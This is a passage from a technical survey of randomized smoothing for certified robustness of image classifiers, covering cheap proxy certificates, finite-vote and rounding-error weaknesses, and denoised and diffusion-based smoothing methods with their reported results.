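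The corrected level accounts for an attacker, who can raise the chance of approval. If the proxy approves a clean image with probability p, it approves an attacked version with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), by the same argument that gives the certified radius. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, an attacker can raise a rate of 1.6% to as much as 5%, so the defender has to keep the rate on clean images at or below 1.6%. The formula applies to a single image, but it extends to the average over images because the bound is concave in p, so the average of the individual bounds cannot exceed the bound calculated from the average p.

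Because the rule adds one to the count, a small sample cannot meet a strict level even with no false approvals. At σ = 0.5, a 5% tolerance requires at least 62 images for a radius of 0.25 and 244 for a radius of 0.5.

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on 2,048 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, at σ = 0.5. Full smoothing used 2,000 noisy copies per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate. The table gives percentages of all images. "Certified" includes images the classifier labelled wrongly, while certified accuracy counts only those it labelled correctly.

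| Radius | Smoothing: certified | Smoothing: certified accuracy | Proxy: certified | Proxy: certified accuracy | Proxy: false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8 | 60.0 | 72.9 | 56.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 53.6 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 54.7 | 47.6 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 45.5 | 41.1 | none | none | none |

At radius 0.14, the proxy lowers certified accuracy by 7.6 points and reduces the number of classifications per image from 2,000 to 51. At 0.50, it lowers certified accuracy by nearly 20 points, and at 0.75, no image passes its check.

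The defender can also use the proxy as a first filter and run full smoothing only on the images it rejects. At radius 0.14 this takes an average of 829 classifications per image and certifies 72.35% of the images, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing alone. The difference of 2.29 points equals the measured rate of false approvals, so the extra images are ones that full smoothing could not certify. Some of them may still be robust, so the measured rate is probably higher than the share of images whose classification an attacker could change. At radius 0.50 the filter rejects three quarters of the images and so avoids only about a quarter of the classifications.

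Some networks have a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change, so a pointwise certificate requires only one classification. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite certified accuracies of 35.0% to 41.2% for the best of these networks at radius 0.14. The proxy's 48.5% is higher, but they warn against a direct comparison because the networks differ and a marginal guarantee is weaker than a pointwise one.

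More computation during calibration makes the proxy less conservative. On a pipeline with a diffusion model in front of a large vision transformer, using 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image raised the certified share at radius 0.38 from 47.6% to 56.0%. It also made approvals possible at radius 0.75, where the proxy certified 38.9% of the images. The variant that uses the least computation needs only one classification in total. It takes both the label and the approval from the same noisy copy, so its guarantee applies to a random answer rather than a fixed label.

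For the imaginary classifier, a proxy that approved every image would satisfy the 5% tolerance, because an attacker can flip only the 2% of photographs with a pocket nearby. An attack on the chow chow, which is one of those photographs, can still succeed every time. The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not choose which clean images arrive. This assumption fails if someone submits only vulnerable photographs, or if the kind of photographs the service receives changes naturally.

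On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, 6% of all approved images were false approvals, but the share was 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. A 5% tolerance applies to failures as a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, so it doesn't mean that 95% of approvals are sound.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrated the proxy separately on 500 different sets of 500 images each. At radius 0, the false-approval rate averaged 5.00% with a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so the rate for a single set can easily exceed the tolerance. They suggest using the proxy where such errors are acceptable, for example to audit large datasets or decide which images need the full certificate.

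### The certified classifier and the deployed vote

The smoothing theorem applies to g, but a real service counts a limited number of votes, and its answer can change from one query to the next. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) objected in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* that the certificate therefore belongs to a theoretical classifier that "does not exist in practice".

The difference matters most near the edge of the certified ball. The chow chow example above has a certified radius of 1.16. A perturbation of size 1.0 can reduce the share of votes for the correct label to 0.63, and one of size 1.15 can reduce it to 0.51, but g returns the same label in both cases.

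At a distance of 1.15, where the correct label has a probability of 0.51, it fails to win more than half of 100 votes about 46% of the time. This falls to 26% with 1,000 votes and 2% with 10,000, and it almost never happens with 100,000. With two labels, PREDICT requires at least 67 of 100 votes to return an answer. This avoids most wrong answers, but PREDICT abstains on nearly four in five queries at a distance of 1.0 and on almost all at 1.15. A certificate from 100,000 votes therefore doesn't guarantee that a service using 100 votes will give the same label throughout the ball.

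The vote is random for an attacker too, so Maho and colleagues define an adversarial example by the probability that it fools the finite vote. Just past the point where g changes its label, an altered image fools the vote only about half the time. To fool a vote of 100 noisy copies four times in five at σ = 0.5, the attacker has to move the image at least 0.06 further.

Maho and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet photographs against three attacks that used only the returned label, with up to 2,000 queries each. The perturbations these attacks needed were at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. Taking fewer votes made the defence harder to attack, although it gives smaller certificates. All three attacks search for the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving an interval, and random answers near the boundary disrupt this search. More noise reduced accuracy without making the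 classifier much more robust. They concluded that settings chosen for large certificates often conflict with those that work best in practice.

That conclusion is based on attacks from 2022 and assumes an attacker who sees only labels. A smaller vote does not move the boundary of g, so it does not remove any of g's adversarial examples. An attacker who knows the base classifier can average its gradients over their own noise, as Athalye and colleagues had already done against other random defences, and so does not need the defender's noisy answers to search. The factor of 30 is evidence that three attacks performed poorly, and robustness is still proven only within the certified radius.

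### Noise the attacker cannot foresee

The lower bound on pA assumes that the noise is independent of the image. If a service used the same 100 noise patterns for every query, the vote would be a deterministic function of the image. An attacker who learned the patterns could then search for an image that the vote misclassifies, even inside the certified radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore assume that the defender draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has chosen the image.

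PREDICT draws new noise for each query, so an attacker can also keep resubmitting the same picture to try to get a wrong label. Each query returns a label different from that of g with probability at most α. With α = 0.001, a thousand submissions may produce one such label. A defender can reduce this risk by lowering α or limiting repeated queries.

The base classifier must also answer each query independently of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another label after that. It would receive a large certificate during the first million calls, but the certificate would later be false.

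### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples that exist only because of this rounding. Their attack moves an image towards the nearest label boundary, stops just inside the computed radius, and then tries many perturbations that differ only in their last digits.

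The first tests used linear classifiers, which have an exact formula for the distance to the boundary, so no attack should succeed within that distance. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about half the time when the size of the perturbation was measured with ordinary arithmetic, and about 5% of the time under a stricter test that bounded its true size from above. Against randomised smoothing on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the success rate reached 21% under the less strict test, compared with the 0.1% that α allows for sampling error.

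Many of these violations are tiny. In one MNIST example, the computed radius of a linear classifier was wrong only in the thirteenth decimal place. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always solve the problem, because the error grows with the number of inputs and calculations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that they could attack even after reducing the radius by 0.1. They propose using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits that are sure to contain the true value, and reporting the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero, but they did not demonstrate the method on smoothed networks.

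Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem, which can put an adversarial example deep inside the certified ball. Adding noise to a number and rounding the result can leave traces of the original number in the last digits. Their simplest classifier takes one number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and answers 1 if the result exactly equals the number it was given. With σ = 0.5, practically all noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test, so 100,000 votes certify a radius of 1.9. But only 46% of noisy copies of 0 pass, so the label changes at a distance of 0.82.

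The smoothing proof fails here because it relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, and rounding can remove almost all of that overlap. Suppose each noisy value of one image has a 99% chance of being a possible noisy value of the other. Over 1,536 values, half the number in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that all of them are possible is about two in ten million. A classifier that uses the last digits can then tell the two images apart, so we can infer almost nothing about the votes at one image from the votes at the other.

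Voráček and Hein used this to build a two-class classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could obtain false certificates this way if it knew a regulator's test images, and compare this to the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers' software detected the laboratory test. They found no substantial effect on the ordinary networks they examined.

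Their repair restricts the noisy copy to whole brightness steps and draws each value directly from the correct probabilities, using random integers and a table calculated to high precision, instead of adding rounded noise to the image. The rounding to whole steps counts as part of the base classifier, so the original theorem applies. The probability that any value in 100,000 noisy ImageNet copies deviates from the intended distribution is less than four in a million. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the standard method's. For the one-number classifier, the certified radius fell to 0.6, which no longer reaches the input 0. The method suits images because their pixels already have whole brightness steps, but inputs with continuous values require more work.

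The extra computing time depends on whether the defender reuses noise across pictures. With 10,000 copies per ImageNet picture, certification took 8.67 seconds when all the pictures shared one set of noise, compared with 8.65 seconds for the standard method. It took 129 seconds with new noise for every picture, a slowdown Voráček and Hein attribute to their implementation. Sharing noise is acceptable on a fixed test set, but if a public service did so, an attacker might learn the patterns. The service would have to accept the delay of drawing new noise or find a faster way to draw it.

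## Adding a denoiser before the classifier

An ordinary network classifies noisy images poorly, so smoothing one normally requires retraining it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a model that removes noise from images, in front of it. For a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet photographs, adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%.

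### Why the certificate survives

The smoothing theorem requires only that the base classifier take in an image and return a label. A denoiser D followed by a classifier h does this, so the pair counts as one base classifier:

f(x + ε) = h(D(x + ε))

The probability pA is now the share of noisy copies that get the top label after denoising and classification, and the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(pA). The proof covers the worst possible base classifier, so the radius holds with any denoiser.

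The defender has to add fresh Gaussian noise to each copy of the incoming image, denoise each copy, and then classify the results and count the votes, in that order. If the defender instead cleaned the chow chow photograph once and then smoothed the classifier around the cleaned picture, a certified radius of 0.5 would cover every picture within 0.5 of the cleaned one. But the attacker alters the photograph before it is cleaned, and a perturbation of 0.1 might move the cleaned picture by 5, far outside the certified radius.

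A certificate remains valid even if the denoiser is poor. If the denoiser leaves too much noise or blurs away the object, the votes split between classes, pA falls, and the radius shrinks or the defence abstains. A denoiser that turned every input into the same picture of a goldfish would get a unanimous vote and the largest radius that N copies allow. Its certificates would be valid because the label would never change, but its certified accuracy would be close to zero because almost all the labels would be wrong.

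Salman and colleagues point out that this denoiser has an easier task than one meant to undo an attack, because the defender knows the distribution of the Gaussian noise, whereas the form of an adversarial perturbation can be hard to predict.

### Training a denoiser for a fixed classifier

Lecuyer and colleagues had already placed a denoising network in front of a large classifier in their work on PixelDP, but then trained the classifier further. Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate denoiser for each noise level.

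They compared two training objectives. The usual one penalises the squared difference between the denoised image and the clean original. The other, which they call the stability objective, penalises the denoiser when the classifier's answer on the denoised image differs from its label for the clean original. The stability objective needs gradients from the classifier, so when the classifier's inner workings were hidden, they used other networks as stand-ins during training. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only slightly lower with stand-ins (31%) than with full access (33%).

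Visual quality is a poor guide to certified accuracy. Denoisers trained for stability certified more images, even though their output looked worse. One such denoiser left strange artefacts in an image of an elephant but still gave better certificates than a denoiser that produced a cleaner picture.

Salman and colleagues also placed denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without any knowledge of the underlying models. On 100 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, smoothing with a denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing without one. To limit the cost, they used only 100 noisy copies per photograph, which limits the certified radius to at most 0.38 at α = 0.001.

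A network trained on noisy images still did better. In the same comparison it reached 52% at radius 0.5 and 39% at radius 1.0, while the best denoiser reached 33% and 14%.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model, a method they call diffusion denoised smoothing. Its developers train such a model by adding known amounts of noise to clean images. For a clean image x and a step number t, the noisy version is

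x_t = √α_t × x + √(1 − α_t) × noise

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The model's schedule sets α_t, which falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Despite the shared letter, it has nothing to do with the failure probability α. The model learns to estimate the clean image from x_t. In practice it usually estimates the noise, and subtracting that gives the image.

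Randomised smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image. To make the two kinds of noise match, divide x_t by √α_t. This gives x plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − α_t)/α_t), so the defender needs the step at which

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

For σ = 0.5 the left side is 0.25, which gives α_t = 0.8. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Find the step t whose α_t matches σ.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α_t, which is 0.89 for σ = 0.5.
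3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify this estimate with an ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every noisy copy and compute the radius from the votes, as in CERTIFY.

These diffusion models expect pixel values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Distances therefore double, and the defender has to halve the radius to state it on the usual scale. If σ is 0.5 on the model's scale and the lower bound on pA is 0.989, the radius is 1.15 on that scale and 0.57 on the usual one.

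The noise level halves in the same way. The published σ values must be on the usual scale, because the results for σ = 0.25 include certified radii of 0.75, which would otherwise exceed the maximum that the sampling budget allows. A reported σ of 0.25 therefore corresponds to 0.5 inside the model, with α_t = 0.8.

### What the diffusion model gained

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a classifier of 305 million parameters, and retrained neither. They certified 1,000 images with N = 10,000. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent at each radius.

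| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The 71.1% at radius 0.5 compares with 33.0% for the custom denoisers of 2020 and 41.0% for a 2021 attempt with an earlier diffusion model. The best network trained specifically for smoothing had reached 57.0%, although BEiT had the advantage of extra training data.

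The lead disappears as the radius grows. At radius 3.0 the method certified 13.1% of the images, while the best specially trained rival certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model "hallucinates" when the noise is very heavy, filling in content from the wrong class.

The sampling budget probably contributed too. Jang, Kim and colleagues note in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) that the specially trained rivals used 100,000 copies per image. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 with 10,000 copies allows at most 3 votes for other labels. With 100,000 copies, it allows about 100, roughly three times the share.

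On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified the whole test set with N = 100,000. They tested two classifiers, a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer (ViT) first trained on a much larger dataset. They also fine-tuned both, training them a little further on denoised images.

| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 56.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 19.0 |
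| Diffusion model and Wide-ResNet | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Diffusion model and ViT | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Neither the Wide-ResNet nor this diffusion model was trained on outside data, so extra data cannot explain the whole improvement over the 2020 results. Fine-tuning improved the Wide-ResNet's results by 6 to 10 points, which suggests that denoised images differ enough from clean ones to cause classification errors.

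Every noisy copy has to pass through two large networks, the denoiser and the classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 25.6 minutes per ImageNet image for diffusion denoised smoothing and 3.0 minutes for plain randomised smoothing. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) also criticises the burden of maintaining two separate models. Researchers still build on the method. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses it for its base classifiers.

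### Why one denoising step beats many

A diffusion model generates a picture in hundreds of small steps. At each step it estimates the finished picture, mixes that estimate with the current noisy picture, and adds a little fresh noise. Diffusion denoised smoothing uses only the estimate from a single step.

A single denoising step produces a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. The full process produces a sharper one, but each addition of noise destroys some information about the original, which the model replaces with invented detail. A classifier may still recognise a blurred dog, but it will give the wrong label if the denoiser has turned the dog into another animal. Carlini and colleagues describe the full process as handing part of the classification to the denoiser, because its output determines what the picture shows. A single step is also hundreds of times faster,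 which matters when each certificate requires 10,000 or more noisy copies of the image.

It is less obvious why a diffusion model should outperform an ordinary denoiser when the defender uses only one step. To investigate, Carlini and colleagues trained several models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how often a ViT labelled the denoised images correctly. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% for a model trained on that level alone, 68.1% for one trained on three levels, and 72.3% for one trained on the full range. Training on other noise levels therefore improved denoising at σ = 0.5. The custom denoisers of 2020 were each trained on a single level.

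The argument against repeated denoising depends on the sampler adding fresh noise along the way. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that adds no noise after the start and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. At σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for the Wide-ResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the ViT. They reported no certified radii for this sampler. The theorem would apply, as it does to other certified designs with repeated denoising, but each noisy copy would take 35 runs of the diffusion model.

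### When the denoiser misjudges the noise

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the difference between clean and denoised images to errors in the estimated noise. If the true noise is σε and the model estimates it as σε̂, subtracting the estimate gives

denoised image = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the noise estimate ε̂ carries over to the denoised image, multiplied by σ. If ε̂ is wrong by 0.2 at some pixel, the denoised value is wrong by 0.1 at σ = 0.5 and by 0.2 at σ = 1.0. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with the noise level. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it trained on, a problem known as covariate shift. The certificates remain valid, but the shift lowers pA and therefore the certified radius.

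Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, as Carlini and colleagues did, exposes it to typical denoising errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that it should also learn from the worst ones. Their method adds random noise to a training image, denoises it once and measures the classifier's error. It then nudges the noise in the direction that increases this error, repeats the denoising with the altered noise, and trains the classifier on the result with the correct label. The denoiser stays the same. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the theorem still applies.

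They tested the method on 100 ImageNet images with N = 10,000 and a classifier of 87 million parameters. The table gives the best certified accuracy over noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0.

| Training of the classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

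Adversarial noise gave the best result at every radius, beating random noise by 1 to 7 points. With 100 images, each percentage has a standard error of roughly three to five points, so this table alone is weak evidence. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial noise also did best at radius 0.75, with a certified accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 48.8% for random noise and 30.6% without fine-tuning, but it did not improve on random noise at radius 0.25.

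Hedayatnia and colleagues also report that the average certified radius on ImageNet rose from 1.31 to 1.37 at σ = 0.5. These averages fit their certified accuracies only if they leave out images the classifier gets wrong. Giving those images a radius of zero, as is usual, would result in a rise from about 1.00 to 1.08, so the reported averages are not comparable with those in most other papers.

Their comparison leaves out the method of Jang and colleagues, who had tackled the same problem a year earlier. Jang and colleagues worried that some denoised images no longer show the original object, so that training on them teaches the classifier wrong labels. They keep only denoised images that the classifier still labels correctly, and apply adversarial training only when it classifies every denoised copy of an image correctly. Without the second restriction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 fell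 to 11%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, this method reached 71.9% at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2.0 while changing only 1% of the classifier's parameters. The figures for adversarial noise are 74% and 40%, but they come from only 100 images, so it is unclear which method is better.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) instead fine-tunes the denoiser and leaves the classifier unchanged. The fine-tuning is meant to correct smoothed classifiers that are often confident in the wrong label. In the comparison by Jang and colleagues, the method certified 54.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

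### Tasks other than classification

Researchers have also applied the method to segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, for example to outline an organ in a medical scan. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) and *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) both put a diffusion model in front of a segmentation network. In the medical version, each pixel has its own vote and its own failure probability. At α = 0.001, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels could have about 50 invalid pixel certificates on average. Confidence in a guarantee for the whole outline is much lower than for a single pixel, because the failure probabilities of all its pixels have to be added up.

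In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion denoising with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, on classification, segmentation, estimating depth from a photograph, and finding other photographs of the same building. They measured accuracy under attack but did not compute certified radii, so their results concern the denoising step and not the guarantee. The table shows the smallest network's performance on clean images.

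| Task | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 94.9 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| Segmentation overlap (%) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 61.3 |
| Retrieval precision (%) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Denoising did almost no harm at low noise but hurt performance on every task at high noise. The largest network had the biggest relative loss, a 57% increase in depth error. In one example, denoising at high noise removed a boat from the image, leaving the segmentation map empty.

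The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 3/255. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 4.6, which is larger than any radius in the ImageNet tables above. With low-noise denoising, classification accuracy was 46.3% under a standard gradient attack but only 2.2% under a stronger one that also applied random transformations to the image. High-noise denoising made all three attacks tested largely ineffective.

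Attacks that included low-noise denoising in their calculations did better against the low-noise defence. Attacks that included high-noise denoising in every step failed even against an undefended network. Belousov and colleagues conclude that heavy noise destroys the adversarial perturbation. However, the attack drew only one noise sample at each of its 50 steps, so its gradients were probably unreliable. Averaging the gradient over many samples might make the attack stronger, so these results may overstate the protection from high-noise denoising.

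## Certified designs with repeated denoising, adaptive noise or generative classifiers

Diffusion denoised smoothing runs a diffusion model once on each noisy copy of an image and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Some later designs change how each noisy copy is classified, by denoising it several times, adding a second noise, or using the diffusion model as the classifier. The smoothing theorem covers any base classifier, even a randomised one, so these designs can keep the original proof. Other designs change the noise level σ from image to image. The theorem assumes a fixed σ, so these designs need a new proof, which several published methods lacked.

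### Repeated denoising and an inner vote

The full reverse process of a diffusion model produces sharp pictures but may invent content. In DensePure (2022), Chaowei Xiao and colleagues run this process several times on each noisy copy with different random seeds, classify every result, and give the copy the most common label. If one result shows an invented lion but most of the others still show a chow chow, the error has little effect.

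Suppose these are the only two labels, and each run gives "chow chow" 70% of the time for every noisy copy. With one run per copy, pA is 0.70 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.26. A majority of five runs is right 84% of the time, which raises the radius to 0.49. On copies where most runs are wrong, the majority vote makes an error more likely. The extra runs don't count towards N because they start from the same noisy copy, so the Clopper–Pearson bound has to use one label per copy.

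*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists DensePure's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 76.6% at radius 0.25, 64.6% at 0.5, 50.4% at 0.75 and 37.4% at 1.0, with N = 100,000. This is no better than one-step denoising with a vision transformer at radius 0.25, but about five points better at 0.75 and 1.0. Fine-tuning that transformer had already achieved about two thirds of this improvement with a single denoising step per copy.

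DensePure's extra runs multiply the denoising time, which is already much longer than the classification time. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) timed how long it took to certify an ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies and a ResNet-50. One denoising step per copy took 553 seconds in total, and classifying the results took 11 seconds.

### DiffSmooth and a second, local noise

Zhang and colleagues repeat the cheap part instead. DiffSmooth labels each noisy copy in three steps:

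1. Denoise the copy once with the diffusion model.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the denoised image m times, at a noise level σ′ no higher than σ.
3. Classify all m versions with a network trained on noisy images, average its scores and return the top label.

The defender then counts these labels over N copies, as in CERTIFY. All three steps are part of the base classifier, so the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(pA), and σ′ affects it only through pA.

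The second, local noise helps because a classifier trained on noisy images does badly on smooth, denoised ones. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images had a certified accuracy of 29.6% when given denoised images directly, and adding local noise raised this to 48.2%. Without a denoiser, local noise only corrupts the image further. In a test at σ = 0.5, adding local noise with σ′ = 0.25 reduced certified accuracy at the same radius from 37.0% to 18.6%.

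Zhang and colleagues also prove that a purified image lands near the original with high probability. Their bound on the distance can be written as

distance ≤ s + σC_η + τC

Here s is the distance between the input to the denoiser and the original image, and σ is on the diffusion model's scale. C_η is slightly larger than the square root of the number of pixel values, τ grows with the noise, and C limits how steeply the density of noisy images changes. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − η over the randomness of the reverse process.

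The certificate relies on the votes and does not need this theorem. At σ = 0.5 on a 224 by 224 photograph, the term σC_η alone is at least 194, about the size of the noise and far larger than any certified radius in these experiments. A picture at that distance from the original could still show a different animal. The theorem also concerns the full reverse process, whereas DiffSmooth uses one step. A second theorem, which the certificate does not need either, shows that the one-step result is close to the average output of the full process if the model's training error is small.

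The headline result is an increase in ImageNet certified accuracy from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5. However, the paper's table gives 38.1% for diffusion denoised smoothing and 38.4% for the same type of classifier, BEiT, trained on noisy images and used without a denoiser. The gain over the better of these is 14.6 points, rather than the headline 17. The table below shows certified accuracy in per cent. DiffSmooth's figures come from 500 images, with the best noise levels for each radius.

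| Defence with BEiT | N | Classifier runs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Trained on noisy images, no denoiser | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| DiffSmooth, m = 21 | 10,000 | 210,000 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 |
| DiffSmooth, m = 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 |

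With an equal number of classifier runs, most of the gain at radius 1.5 disappears. The smaller sampling budget explains much of this. DiffSmooth reached 53.0% at σ = 0.5, but 2,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 1.35 at that noise level, so the 2,000-copy version has to use σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0, DiffSmooth reached only 43.0% even with the full budget.

Counting classifier runs also overstates DiffSmooth's relative compute, since its lower-compute version runs the diffusion model only a fifth as often as the competing method. With a ResNet-50, raising m from 1 to 21 increased the time per image by 38%, from 564 to 776 seconds. The increase would be larger for BEiT because the network is much bigger.

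On CIFAR-10 with N = 100,000, DiffSmooth reached a certified accuracy of 65.6% at radius 0.5 and 43.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 63.2% and 39.4% for the best adversarially trained method that also used extra data. Local noise raised the time per image from 97 seconds with m = 1 to 240 seconds with m = 21, a larger relative increase than for bigger images because small images are quick to denoise.

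### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion classifier identifies what is in an image using a diffusion model that can take a label to guide denoising, so it needs no separate classification network. The defender adds noise to the image, then uses the model to remove the noise once for each candidate label, such as "chow chow" or "lion". The classifier chooses the label that gives the best reconstruction.

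For an image x and a label y, the score is

score(y) = −Σ w_t × average of ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖²

The sum runs over noise levels σ_t with weights w_t, and h(x_t, σ_t, y) is the model's estimate of the clean image given the noisy image x_t and the label y. Up to scaling and a constant, this score is a lower bound on the log of the probability the model assigns to the image given the label. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem turns the scores into class probabilities.

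Chen and colleagues first certified this classifier directly. Its scores already average over Gaussian noise, so they cannot change abruptly, and a proven limit on their rate of change gives a certified radius. This radius cannot exceed 0.39 and averaged 0.156 in their tests. The limit is very conservative because it has to allow for the fastest possible change along the whole path of the perturbation.

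Smoothing gives larger radii, but it needs a base classifier for images that are already noisy. The ordinary diffusion classifier expects clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived two noised diffusion classifiers. The exact version, EPNDC, bounds the probability of the noisy copy itself and uses only noise levels above the one already present. The approximate version, APNDC, works as follows:

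1. Denoise the noisy copy once without a label hint.
2. Add more noise to the noisy copy, at a range of higher levels.
3. Denoise each of these versions with each label as a hint.
4. Choose the label whose estimates come closest, in a weighted sum, to the estimate from step 1.

Neither version computes the true probabilities, but the smoothing certificate doesn't require them.

Chen and colleagues tested 512 CIFAR-10 images with N = 10,000, a tenth of the usual number of samples. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent and includes DensePure, which used a larger N, for comparison.

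| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 76.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Denoising, then the ordinary diffusion classifier | 68.8 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | 77.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

At radius 0.5, the largest APNDC reached 70.7%, compared with DensePure's 64.6%, even though APNDC's diffusion model used no outside training data and DensePure's classifier did. At radius 1.0, they differed by less than one point, which is within sampling error, but APNDC's smaller budget hurts it most at large radii.

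The number of diffusion model runs per image is the number of noisy copies times the number of noise levels times the number of labels. For CIFAR-10 this is about 10 million with 100 levels and 100 million with 1,000. Chen and colleagues state figures ten times higher. They also report 400 million runs for DensePure, four times their 100-level figure, but the true ratio depends on whether both counts contain the same error.

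The full calculation would be infeasible with 1,000 labels, but two changes reduce it. Using the same noisy images for every label removes much of the random variation from the comparison, so as few as eight noise levels were enough on CIFAR-10. A method called Sift-and-Refine then quickly discards unlikely labels and uses the remaining computation on the rest. Both changes are part of the base classifier, so the certificate remains valid.

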